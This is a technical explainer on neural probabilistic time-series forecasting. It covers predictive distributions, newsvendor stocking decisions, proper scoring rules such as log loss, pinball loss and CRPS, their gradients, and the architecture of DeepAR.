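# Deep probabilistic forecasting: how neural networks are made to output distributions instead of single numbers

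## What a probabilistic forecast is and how a neural network can give one

Time series forecasting uses a quantity's past values to predict its future ones. The quantity might be the daily sales of a product, the hourly load on a power grid, or the weekly number of hospital admissions. A point forecast is a single number for each future time step. A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the values the quantity may take, called the predictive distribution. The number of future steps a forecast covers is its horizon.

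A point forecast is usually an estimate of the expected value, though it can also be the median or another quantile, according to *Neural forecasting*, a survey from Amazon's research group (Benidis, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2020). A single number doesn't show how far off the outcome may be, which is what matters to many users. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of health authorities planning hospital capacity, grid operators balancing supply and demand, and hydrologists assessing flood risk. It adds that risk management in finance depends more on the tails of the distribution than on the expected outcome.

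### Four ways to write down a distribution

In an inventory exercise on MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop will sell 5, 6, 7 or 8 Christmas ornaments with probabilities 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25. A list of probabilities like this is the most direct form of a predictive distribution when the outcome is a count. For a continuous quantity, such as temperature, a density replaces the list. A density is a curve, and the area under it over any range of values is the probability that the outcome falls in that range.

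The cumulative distribution function, F(y), is the probability that the outcome is at or below y. For the ornaments, adding up the probabilities from the lowest value gives 0.20 at 5, 0.45 at 6, 0.75 at 7 and 1.00 at 8. Inverting this function gives the quantiles. The quantile at level 0.9 is the smallest value at which F is at least 0.9, which here is 8. The median is the quantile at level 0.5, which here is 7. Two quantiles form an interval, and for a continuous quantity the interval between levels 0.1 and 0.9 holds 80% of the probability. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, point out that quantiles at many closely spaced levels amount to an estimate of the whole distribution.

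The remaining form is a set of random draws. Over several time steps, each draw is a sample path, one simulated future trajectory from the first step to the last. For a single step, the four forms are largely interchangeable, since enough draws give the quantiles and a fine enough set of quantiles gives the density. This no longer holds over several steps, because a marginal distribution covers only one step, while a joint distribution covers several steps together with their dependence. For example, a shop that reorders once a week needs the distribution of the week's total demand. Seven daily distributions are not enough to determine it, because the total varies more if busy days tend to come together than if they fall independently. With sample paths from the joint distribution, the shop can add up the demand along each path and look at the spread of the sums.

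A predictive distribution should be calibrated and sharp. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, demand should be at or below the 0.9 quantile on about nine days in ten. A related measure, coverage, is the share of outcomes that fall inside a given interval. Sharpness is how narrow the forecasts are. A forecaster who issued the same year-round distribution every day could be well calibrated over the year but of little help in predicting demand in a particular month, such as December.

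### Why the shop should not stock the mean

Suppose that the shop loses 9 on each unit of demand it cannot meet and 1 on each unit left over. Write Y for the unknown demand, Q for the stock and F for the cumulative distribution function of Y, which for the moment is continuous. The expected cost, and the condition for its minimum, are:

C(Q) = 9 · E[max(Y − Q, 0)] + 1 · E[max(Q − Y, 0)]

C′(Q) = −9 · (1 − F(Q)) + 1 · F(Q) = 0, so F(Q) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

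The best stock is the 0.9 quantile of demand. One more unit saves 9 if demand exceeds the current stock and costs 1 if it does not, so it is worth adding units until the chance of running out falls to one in ten. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The general rule is to stock the quantile at level underage / (underage + overage), where underage is the cost of being one unit short and overage is the cost of having one left over. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, a set of University of Athens course notes, derives the rule in the same way. The second derivative of the expected cost is never negative, so the rule minimizes that cost.

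The ornaments show what is at stake. With the same losses of 9 and 1, the expected results for each possible stock are:

| Stock | F(stock) | Expected units short | Expected units left over | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 14.40 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 7.40 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 2.90 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Mean demand is 6.6. A manager who rounds it up and stocks 7 pays about twice as much, on average, as one who stocks 8. In the original exercise, a missed sale instead loses a $25 margin and an unsold ornament loses $15 in the January markdown, so the critical level is 25/40, or 0.625, and the right order is 7. Because the right order depends on the costs even when the forecast is the same, the forecaster has good reason to deliver the distribution and let whoever knows the costs choose the order. Even if a missed sale and an unsold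 ornament cost the same, the shop should stock the median, which differs from the mean whenever demand is lopsided.

Two products with the same mean demand can also need different stock levels. Demand for each may be normally distributed with a mean of 100, but with a standard deviation of 5 for one and 20 for the other. If the shop loses 9 on each unit it is short and 1 on each unit left unsold, it should hold about 106 units of the first product and 126 of the second. Wen, Torkkola and colleagues (2017), in *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster*, use unequal costs of this kind as their main argument against forecasting only the mean. The mean minimises the squared error, which treats a forecast that is ten too high the same as one that is ten too low.

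### The parts of a neural forecaster

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the observed data. A forecasting network can be divided into a backbone, which summarises the past of the series as a list of numbers, and an output head, the last layer, which turns this summary into a forecast. The backbone may be a recurrent network, which reads the series one step at a time and carries a memory forward, a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series, or a transformer, which weighs all the past steps against one another. Point and probabilistic forecasters differ most in the head. In the simplest case, described by Benidis and colleagues, the head outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, and the variance must pass through a function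 that keeps it positive.

Classical methods mostly fit a separate model to each series. A global model learns a single set of weights from many series together, such as the sales of each of a retailer's products. According to *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), pooling the series makes it possible to fit more complex models without overfitting, and to use the behaviour of similar products to forecast a new one with little or no history.

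Covariates are extra inputs known alongside the series, such as price or day of the week. Wen and colleagues sort them by availability. Some are known only for the past, some are also known for the future, such as holidays and planned promotions, and some never change, such as a product's category. The distinction matters because a model that takes next week's price as an input is usable only if someone already knows or can assume that price.

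To forecast more than one step ahead, a recursive model predicts the next step, feeds the prediction back in as though it were an observation, and repeats. A direct model outputs all the steps at once. A recursive model's early errors carry forward into later steps, which is the main reason Wen and colleagues give for preferring direct forecasts.

A pretrained forecasting model, also called a time series foundation model, is a large network trained on many datasets that people then apply to new series without retraining. It still needs an output head to turn its summary of the past into a distribution.

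### Three routes to a distribution

Ordinary training, which minimises the squared error, teaches a network to output a single number rather than a distribution. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) shows that, with unlimited data and enough flexibility, this number converges to the conditional average, the mean of the target for the given inputs. The remaining error gives the average variance around that mean. Together they define a Gaussian forecast whose centre moves with the inputs but whose width is the same everywhere. This describes a retailer's sales poorly, since sales in a promotion week are harder to predict than sales in an ordinary one. The average may even be a value that never occurs. In Bishop's example, a robot arm can reach the same point with different joint angles, and the average of two correct settings need not be correct.

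Tim Januschowski, then at Amazon, described three ways past this limit in his contribution to the encyclopaedic review by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), *Forecasting*:

- The network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution, and the distribution's formula does the rest. DeepAR, the model of Salinas and colleagues, is his main example.
- The network outputs the values of selected quantiles, which mark out the distribution at the chosen levels, as in MQ-RNN, the model of Wen and colleagues.
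- The network supplies part of an existing probabilistic model, and that model produces the distribution. Rangapuram, Seeger and colleagues, in *Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting*, do so with a state space model, in which a hidden state such as level and season evolves with noise and generates the observations. Wang, Smola and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Factors for Forecasting*, start from a factor model, in which many series are weighted sums of a few shared series plus individual noise.

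Januschowski called this selection subjective and far from comprehensive. He groups networks that output an entire quantile function, built from splines (curves made of joined pieces), with networks that output distribution parameters, although the spline networks output quantiles. This grouping makes sense if the criterion is whether the output defines a full distribution. A spline does so because it covers every level between 0 and 1, whereas a network with outputs at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 leaves the distribution unspecified between those levels and, more seriously, beyond them.

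He also left out Bayesian deep learning, for lack of space. Tyralis and Papacharalampous define the predictive distribution in its original Bayesian sense, as an average over all the parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data. The neural models named above each use a single fitted set of weights, so their distributions describe how the series varies if the fitted network is right, and ignore uncertainty about the weights. Ignoring that uncertainty may matter little with half a million series to learn from, but it probably matters a lot with twenty short ones.

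Besher and colleagues instead classify methods by where uncertainty enters the forecasting process. They mainly distinguish methods that learn the distribution as part of the model from methods that add uncertainty to an existing model's forecasts, for instance by combining several models or by widening intervals to match past errors. All three of Januschowski's routes belong to the first group, but a user can also apply a method from the second group to the output of any of them.

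### Origins

Two of the routes are older than deep learning. Bishop's 1994 mixture density network used an ordinary network's outputs to set the parameters of a mixture of Gaussians, and can in principle represent any conditional distribution. According to Tyralis and Papacharalampous, Nix and Weigend published a network that output a mean and a variance that same year, and James Taylor later introduced the first quantile regression neural network. Taylor's *A Quantile Regression Neural Network Approach to Estimating the Conditional Density* (2000) forecast the distribution of exchange-rate returns over several days for financial risk management, and compared the results with quantiles from GARCH, a standard statistical model of changing volatility.

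Forecasters made limited use of these ideas for well over a decade. Benidis and colleagues report that most neural forecasting studies of the 1980s and 1990s used a single hidden layer and produced point forecasts, generally one step ahead, with mixed results. Then, around the same time, researchers gained better ways to initialise and optimise deep networks, faster processors, much larger datasets, and software that computes gradients automatically. The software is particularly important for probabilistic forecasting. Januschowski remarks that a modeller can now write an unusual loss in code and test it almost at once, whereas earlier researchers had to derive the gradients by hand, as Bishop did over several pages of his report.

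Amazon needed forecasts to keep millions of products in stock and had the data to train neural networks, and its researchers wrote much of the early work on deep probabilistic forecasting. Their models include DeepAR and MQ-RNN (2017), Deep State Space Models (2018) and Deep Factors (2019). Academic forecasters were more cautious about deep learning until a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network won the M4 competition, a large public contest, by a wide margin.

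In 2020 Januschowski named two open problems. Most of the models treated the series as independent, and they needed large collections of series to train on, while many real forecasting problems involve only a few. Pretrained models have since changed the second problem, because users no longer have to supply the large collection themselves. Besher and colleagues describe how these models can make probabilistic forecasts with little or no training on the task at hand. They say the models raise new questions, including how well calibrated the forecasts are and how well they transfer to new kinds of data.

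## Choosing the loss function

A probabilistic forecasting network learns from a loss that compares the predicted distribution with the one value that occurred. For next week's sales, for example, we will see only a single draw from the true distribution. The loss must therefore be lowest, on average over many draws, when the predicted distribution equals the true one.

Statisticians call a function that grades a distribution against an outcome a scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the theory in a report that became a journal article in 2007. Write ℓ(F, y) for the loss of forecast F when the outcome is y, and let Y have the distribution G. The rule is proper if

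E[ℓ(G, Y)] ≤ E[ℓ(F, Y)] for every F and G

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. Minimising the average of a strictly proper loss recovers the true parameters as the data grow, provided that the chosen family of distributions contains the true one.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. One scores a forecast by the density it gave to the outcome, with higher density being better. Gneiting and Raftery tried it on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a Gaussian centred on the average of five runs of a weather model, with a standard deviation r times that of the runs. The typical error was about 1.55 times the spread of the runs, so r should have been above 1. The best score came at r = 0.05, which amounts to claiming almost no uncertainty.

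### Why squared error cannot teach a network its own uncertainty

Suppose a network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and is trained to minimise (y − μ)². The loss does not depend on σ, so its gradient with respect to σ is zero and training cannot fit σ to the data. Squared error is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, because every distribution with the right mean has the same minimum expected loss.

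Scoring random draws from the forecast brings σ into the loss, but makes matters worse. If X is a draw from a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E[(X − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

When samples from a forecast are scored by squared error, the expected loss is lowest when the forecast's standard deviation σ is zero, whatever the data look like. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) gives the same result for language models that answer a numerical question several times, where any spread of the answers around the conditional mean raises the expected squared error.

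### The log-likelihood loss

The log-likelihood loss, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For counts, a probability replaces the density. For a Gaussian forecast it is

ℓ(F, y) = −log f(y) = ½ log(2π) + log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The log σ term penalizes wide forecasts, and the last term penalizes narrow forecasts that miss. The rule is strictly proper because forecasting f when the true density is g raises the expected loss by ∫ g(y) log(g(y)/f(y)) dy. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only if the two densities agree.

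A probability density has no upper limit, which causes problems when a network fits a continuous distribution to data with exact repeats, such as days with zero sales. The network can place an ever narrower spike on zero and push the negative log-likelihood towards minus infinity without forecasting any better. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem occurred in a public forecasting challenge in 2005. Using a discrete distribution for counts avoids it, as does using a loss based on the cumulative distribution function.

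### The quantile loss

The quantile loss, or pinball loss, grades a single quantile forecast q at level τ:

ρ_τ(y, q) = τ · max(y − q, 0) + (1 − τ) · max(q − y, 0)

At level 0.9, this loss is one tenth of the shop's cost in the newsvendor example. The two weights are easy to swap by mistake. The DeepAR preprint reverses them, and a network trained on that version would learn the 0.1 quantile instead of the 0.9.

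The newsvendor calculation located the minimum with a derivative, which requires continuous demand. A direct comparison also covers counts. Let q be the quantile at level τ, the smallest value with F(q) ≥ τ, and raise the forecast from q to q + d. Every outcome at or below q then costs (1 − τ)d more, and an outcome above q saves at most τd. The expected loss therefore changes by at least

(1 − τ)d · F(q) − τd · (1 − F(q)) = d · (F(q) − τ) ≥ 0

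Now lower the forecast from q to q − d. Every outcome at or above q costs τd more, and an outcome below q saves at most (1 − τ)d, so the change is at least

τd · P(Y ≥ q) − (1 − τ)d · P(Y < q) = d · (τ − P(Y < q)) ≥ 0

The last step holds because q is the smallest value at which F reaches τ, so the probability of an outcome strictly below q is at most τ. Neither move lowers the expected loss, which completes the proof.

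Gneiting and Raftery prove more generally that the expected loss is still minimized at the quantile when the same increasing function is applied to both the forecast and the outcome. A network can therefore learn the quantiles of log sales, and exponentiating them gives the quantiles of sales without bias. This does not work for means, since the exponential of mean log sales is generally below mean sales.

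### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole cumulative distribution function:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The indicator 1{y ≤ x} is 0 when x is below the outcome y and 1 otherwise. If the shop sells 7 Christmas ornaments, the CRPS of the ornament forecast is 0.20² + 0.45² + (1 − 0.75)² = 0.305 ornaments, with one term for each unit step from 5 to 8.

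The CRPS is also twice the quantile loss integrated over all levels:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ ρ_τ(y, F⁻¹(τ)) dτ

To see why, take a point x below the outcome. It lies between the quantile and the outcome for every level τ up to F(x), and each level contributes 2τ. Integrating 2τ from 0 to F(x) gives F(x)², matching the first formula at x. Points above the outcome give (1 − F(x))² by the same argument. For the ornaments, the quantile losses integrate to 0.1525, half of 0.305.

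With a finite set of quantiles, a weighted sum of quantile losses replaces the integral. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026), a study of electricity load, uses the 99 percentiles and gives each quantile loss a weight of 0.02, twice the spacing between levels. The tails contribute little to the total. In that study, a correction to the load forecast improved the quantile loss at the 1% level by 14% but lowered the CRPS only from 285 to 281 megawatts. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), researchers often use a scaled sum of quantile losses to compare pretrained forecasting models because some of those models output only quantiles.

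A further form needs only random draws. With X and X′ drawn independently from the forecast,

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

For a single-number forecast, the second term of the CRPS is zero and only the absolute error remains. For a distribution, that term offsets part of the penalty for spreading out, while squared error averaged over draws has no such offset. Both terms can be estimated from samples, so any network that can generate samples can train on the CRPS. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) lists several recent weather models that do. The energy score extends the formula to vectors, such as whole trajectories.

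For a Gaussian forecast no sampling is necessary. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with Φ and φ as the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density,

CRPS = σ · [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

The CRPS and the quantile loss are measured in the units of the series, so a product that sells a thousand times as much as another has losses about a thousand times as large. A global model trained on raw sales would mostly fit the bestsellers. *Observation Assimilation Transformer* (2026), which estimates weather conditions from scattered stations, applies the closed-form CRPS to normalised data, and a retailer's model also needs normalised data. By contrast, rescaling a series only adds a constant to the log loss.

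### When the scores disagree

Suppose that the outcome is 16 and that two Gaussian forecasts both had a mean of 10.

| Forecast | Standard deviation | z | Log loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.0 | 6.11 | 4.87 |
| B | 20 | 0.3 | 3.96 | 5.39 |

Forecast B has the lower log loss and forecast A the lower CRPS. Most of A's log loss comes from z²/2, which is 4.5 here and grows with the square of the miss. Far from the centre, the Gaussian CRPS is close to |y − μ| − 0.56σ, so A's CRPS is slightly less than the six units by which its mean missed. B is so wide that its CRPS would be 4.67 even if the outcome equalled its mean.

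Averaged over many outcomes, log loss and the CRPS are both lowest for the true distribution. They can rank imperfect forecasts differently, however, and in practice all forecasts are somewhat wrong. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares a forecast with double the true variance and one with half of it. For a standard normal outcome, doubling the variance adds 0.097 to the expected log loss and halving it adds 0.153. Doubling adds 0.020 to the expected CRPS and halving adds 0.014. Selecting models by log loss therefore tends to favour forecasts that are too wide, while selecting by CRPS tends to favour forecasts that are too narrow.

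Buchweitz and colleagues prove that when a forecast differs from the truth only in scale, the CRPS penalizes it more for being too wide than for being too narrow by the same factor. The log loss does the opposite for normal, Laplace and gamma scales, but it penalizes overestimating the rate of a Poisson distribution more than underestimating it by the same factor. In data from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub and the M5 retail competition, forecasters with unusually wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under log loss as under CRPS.

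The pressure forecasts show the same split. The best multiplier for the spread was 2.41 under log loss and 1.62 under CRPS. The multiplier had to be 1.78 for the 50% interval to contain half of the outcomes, and 2.11 for the 90% interval to contain nine tenths of them. Log loss therefore made both intervals too wide, and CRPS made both too narrow. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the high multiplier under log loss to occasions when the five runs nearly coincided but the outcome was far from them.

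Forecasters disagree about whether a forecast should get credit for placing probability near the outcome. Log loss gives none, because it depends only on the density at the outcome itself. The statistician José Bernardo defended this in 1979, arguing that only the probability near the true value matters to a scientific conclusion. *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026) also argues for log loss as the common standard for training and evaluation, since classification already relies on it. Atmospheric scientists have wanted a near miss to score better than a wild one, as it does under the CRPS. Distance clearly matters to a shop, because an error of two units costs less than an error of two hundred.

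### Gradients

Training uses the loss only through its derivatives with respect to the network's outputs, and these differ more sharply between the log loss and the CRPS than the losses themselves do. In the Gaussian log loss, μ appears only in (y − μ)²/(2σ²), so the derivative with respect to μ is the error μ − y divided by the variance. In the derivative of the CRPS with respect to μ, the terms that contain the normal density φ cancel.

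| Loss | Output | Derivative | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian log loss | μ | (μ − y)/σ² | unbounded |
| Gaussian log loss | σ | 1/σ − (y − μ)²/σ³ | unbounded |
| Quantile loss | q | −τ if y > q; 1 − τ if y < q | two values |
| Gaussian CRPS | μ | 1 − 2Φ(z) | −1 to 1 |
| Gaussian CRPS | σ | 2φ(z) − 1/√π | −0.56 to 0.23 |

The quantile loss has a kink at y = q, where software usually sets the derivative to zero or to the slope on one side.

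**Outliers** affect training more under the log loss than under the CRPS or the quantile loss. Suppose a data error turns the outcome of 16 into 30. Forecast A's log loss rises from 6.11 to 51.6, and its derivative with respect to the mean goes from −1.5 to −5. The derivative for the standard deviation goes from −4 to −49.5, so this one point widens the forecast far more than an ordinary point would. Under the CRPS, the derivative for the mean was already −0.997 at 16 and can't go below −1. The quantile loss at level 0.9 has a derivative of −0.9 for any outcome above the forecast, however far above it is.

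The width that minimises each loss shows the same contrast. For a single error e, the log loss is lowest at σ² = e². The CRPS is lowest where φ(z) = 1/(2√π), which gives a wider forecast, with σ² = e²/ln 2, as *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models* (2020) found. Over many errors, though, the log loss sets σ² to the mean squared error, which a few extreme points can dominate, whereas each point has a bounded influence under the CRPS.

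This robustness is a drawback if the errors really are Gaussian, because the CRPS then needs more data than log loss to reach the same precision. By the usual large-sample formulas, it needs about 5% more to estimate the mean and about 24% more to estimate the standard deviation. Robustness is also a drawback if the extreme values are real. A retailer whose sales jump tenfold before a storm wants the forecast to reflect such jumps.

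Gaussian log loss can keep a network from improving its predictions where it fits the data poorly. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) analyses this problem. The gradient for the mean has the size of the error divided by the predicted variance, so an error of 6 gives a gradient of size 1.5 when the variance is 4, but only 0.015 when it is 400. Early in training, the quickest way to reduce the loss on poorly fitted points is to raise the variance. This shrinks the gradient for the mean, so the mean hardly improves and the variance stays high. If the predicted variance matches the squared error everywhere, the gradient for the mean has size 1/|error|, and the worst-fitted points have the least influence. A sales model could therefore treat promotion weeks as noisy when it has merely not yet learned how promotions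 affect sales.

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a plain sine curve with very little noise. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve after 100,000 updates. The same task under Gaussian log loss still had a poor fit after ten million updates, with part of the curve flattened and covered by a wide uncertainty band. Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's log loss by a power of its predicted variance:

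ℓ_β = ⌊σ^(2β)⌋ · [ log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) ]

β-NLL multiplies each example's log loss by ⌊σ^(2β)⌋, where the brackets mean that training treats the weight as a constant. The derivative with respect to the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). Setting β = 0 gives ordinary log loss, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error while the network still learns a variance. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* recommends starting with β = 0.5, which divides the residual by σ instead of σ². It also advises monitoring the ordinary log loss, because the weights change during training and make the value of β-NLL a poor measure of progress.

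In a simulation where a robot arm picks up and places an object, β = 0.5 cut the typical error in predicting the object's motion from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and also improved the log-likelihood. In a simpler task with a sliding object, ordinary log loss had neglected the points where objects interacted, which were the most important to predict. On a depth-estimation task, β = 0.5 slightly improved the errors but worsened the log-likelihood from −4.52 to −7.50. None of these tests involved time series forecasting, though the gradients are the same there. If the hard points are truly noisy, giving them less weight is correct, but no loss can separate noise from a pattern the network has yet to learn.

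The CRPS has the same problem in a milder form. When the error is small relative to σ, the derivative of the CRPS with respect to the mean is about 0.8(μ − y)/σ, which depends on σ in the same way as the gradient of β-NLL with β = 0.5. The CRPS gradient for forecast B's mean is −0.24, about a quarter of forecast A's, whereas under log loss it is a hundredth of A's.

The choice of loss function affects the optimiser, which uses the loss's gradients to update the network's weights. Under squared error, a residual ten times as large gives a gradient ten times as large. Under the quantile loss, the gradient depends only on whether the forecast is too high or too low, not on how far off it is. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) argues that this suits Adam-type optimisers poorly. Adam sets the size of each weight's step from the relative variance of past gradients, and gradients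 with only two values provide little information for this. The paper gives this as a reason for pairing the quantile loss with a different optimiser, NorMuon, in its pretrained model.

The argument is plausible but applies less to large batches. The quantile-loss gradient, averaged over many outcomes from the same distribution, is F(q) − τ, the difference between the probability of an outcome at or below q and the target probability. This average shrinks smoothly as q approaches the quantile. The gradient from a single outcome does not shrink, so with small batches the forecast keeps fluctuating around the quantile until the learning rate falls.

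The Gaussian log loss can produce enormous gradients when σ is close to zero. A lower limit on σ prevents them, but it also limits how narrow a forecast can be.

### Training the same network under both losses

Few experiments change only the loss. The most direct recent one comes from Wang (2026), in *Noise Titration*. The network, Fern, outputs a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, and Wang trained it on simulated chaotic and random systems with either log loss or CRPS, using the same two random seeds. Of the 16 combinations of system and horizon, the CRPS version had the lower test CRPS in 15. More surprisingly, it also had the lower squared error in the same 15. A selection of the results, for a horizon of 64 steps except where noted:

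| System | Squared error, CRPS-trained | Squared error, log-loss-trained | CRPS, CRPS-trained | CRPS, log-loss-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz (chaotic) | 0.830 | 1.341 | 0.371 | 0.555 |
| Lorenz with regime switches | 2.275 | 3.772 | 0.380 | 0.908 |
| Rössler (chaotic), 192 steps | 0.0345 | 0.0159 | 0.0775 | 0.0712 |
| Double well (random) | 0.0485 | 0.0562 | 0.1245 | 0.1353 |
| Seasonal autoregression | 0.0534 | 0.0633 | 0.1326 | 0.1444 |

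One would expect these better means under CRPS from the analysis by Seitzer and colleagues. The advantage is largest on the chaotic systems, which contain no random noise, so the predicted variance can become tiny on a well-fitted stretch, which then dominates training. Sales data are much noisier, so the smaller gains on the random systems are probably a better guide to them.

However, the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the CRPS version used eight samples per forecast in training and 96 in evaluation, while the log-loss version used four and 32. Scoring on CRPS also favours the network that trained on it. According to Wang, the CRPS version left the covariance matrix uncalibrated, so Wang kept log loss for the tests that depended on that matrix.

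*MVG-CRPS* (2024) trained existing neural forecasters, including GPVar and N-HiTS, on real series, using either log loss or a CRPS-type loss for multivariate Gaussians. In its plots of electricity forecasts, the log-loss version of GPVar occasionally gave much wider intervals than the CRPS version, which the paper attributes to outliers. The difference is in the direction expected from the gradients, but plots of a few chosen series are weaker evidence than averages over all of them.

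These results justify trying the CRPS or β-NLL when a Gaussian forecaster trained on log loss has poor means or implausibly wide intervals. Both are easier to test than a new backbone. The comparison should report both log loss and CRPS on held-out data, because a model that scores better on one may do so by predicting distributions that are too wide or too narrow.

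## Outputting the parameters of a standard distribution

DeepAR, which Salinas and colleagues built at Amazon, is the best-known forecaster that outputs the parameters of a standard distribution. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) still used it as a baseline for a new pretrained model.

### How DeepAR works

DeepAR processes a series one time step at a time. Write y_t for the value at step t, such as a week's sales, x_t for the covariates, and h_t for the recurrent state, a list of numbers that summarises the past. At each step the network computes

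h_t = LSTM(h_{t−1}, y_{t−1}, x_t)

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state to keep. DeepAR stacks three LSTM layers. Its covariates include the age of the series, the position in the calendar, and a learned vector for the product category.

The head turns the state into parameters. For a Gaussian forecast it computes

μ_t = w_μ · h_t + b_μ

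σ_t = softplus(w_σ · h_t + b_σ), where softplus(a) = log(1 + e^a)

The weights w and b are the same for every step and every series. The softplus function keeps the standard deviation positive. It maps 5 to 5.007, 0 to 0.69 and −5 to 0.007.

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, summed over time steps and series. The input y_{t−1} is always the true past value, even in the part of the series that the network is learning to forecast. The network's state therefore depends only on observed data, and a single pass through the series gives the loss and its gradients. A state space model with a noisy hidden state would require inferring that state first.

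Salinas and colleagues cut many overlapping windows out of each series to use as training examples. Some windows start before the product existed, with zeros in place of the missing sales, so that the network learns how new products behave. In weeks when a product was out of stock, its recorded sales understate demand, so they propose feeding in a draw from the model's own forecast instead and leaving those weeks out of the loss. Otherwise, low sales would lead to low forecasts, smaller orders and more empty shelves.

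To forecast, DeepAR processes the known history, then draws a random value from the next week's distribution and uses it as the input for the week after. Repeating this up to the forecast horizon gives one sample path. Salinas and colleagues drew 200 paths per series. Because each draw changes the distributions that follow it, the values in a path depend on one another. When the researchers shuffled the draws between paths, forecasts of nine-week totals became less well calibrated.

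The network thus trains on true values but forecasts from its own draws. This mismatch causes serious problems in language tasks, but Salinas and colleagues saw no harm from it in forecasting. They also tried scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's draws into the training inputs, but it slowed training and did not significantly improve accuracy.

### The Gaussian and negative binomial likelihoods

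DeepAR's experiments used a Gaussian for real-valued data and a negative binomial distribution for counts. The Gaussian density is

f(y) = exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

The negative binomial has a mean μ and a shape parameter α, both positive, so both go through a softplus. With Γ as the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers, the probability of selling y units is

P(y) = Γ(y + 1/α) / (y! · Γ(1/α)) · (1 / (1 + αμ))^(1/α) · (αμ / (1 + αμ))^y

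The variance of the negative binomial is μ + αμ², where μ is the mean. The first term comes from the randomness of individual purchases. If purchases arrive independently at a steady rate, sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The second term comes from variation in the rate itself, which in a real shop changes from week to week for reasons the network has no data on, such as weather or a competitor's sale. If the rate follows a gamma distribution with mean μ and variance αμ², sales follow a negative binomial. As α approaches zero, the distribution becomes a Poisson.

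If a product's sales follow a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 4 and a shape of 0.5, the variance is 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12. The chance of selling nothing is (1 / (1 + 0.5 × 4))^(1/0.5) = (1/3)² = 1/9, or about 11%. Under a Poisson distribution with the same mean, it is e⁻⁴, or about 2%.

| | Poisson, mean 4 | Negative binomial, mean 4, shape 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 12 |
| Chance of zero sales | 1.8% | 11.1% |
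| Quantile at level 0.9 | 7 | 9 |
| Chance of 12 or more sales | 0.09% | 3.9% |

A shop that loses 9 on each missed sale and 1 on each leftover unit should stock 9 units under the negative binomial and 7 under the Poisson.

### Series of very different sizes

Salinas and colleagues plotted the average weekly sales of half a million Amazon products and found roughly a power law, with many slow sellers and a few very fast ones. This wide range causes two problems for a global model.

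The first is numerical. The inputs and the required outputs may be near 1 for one product and near 10,000 for another, while the nonlinear functions inside the network work well only over a limited range. DeepAR therefore divides each series' inputs by a scale factor s, equal to 1 plus the average of its past values, and undoes the division in the parameters. With o_μ and o_α as the raw outputs of the network, the negative binomial head computes

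μ = s · softplus(o_μ)

α = softplus(o_α) / √s

Real-valued series can be rescaled beforehand, but counts modelled with a negative binomial cannot, because that distribution assigns zero probability to non-integer values such as 2.7 sales.

Suppose a product has sold 3 units a week on average, so that s = 4, and both raw outputs are 0.541, for which softplus is 1. The parameters are then μ = 4 and α = 0.5, which give the distribution in the table above. For a product with s = 400, the same raw outputs give μ = 400 and α = 0.05. The standard deviation is 87% of the mean for the slow seller and 23% for the fast one. The square root therefore makes the forecast distributions of fast sellers narrower relative to their means by default, though the network can override this through o_α.

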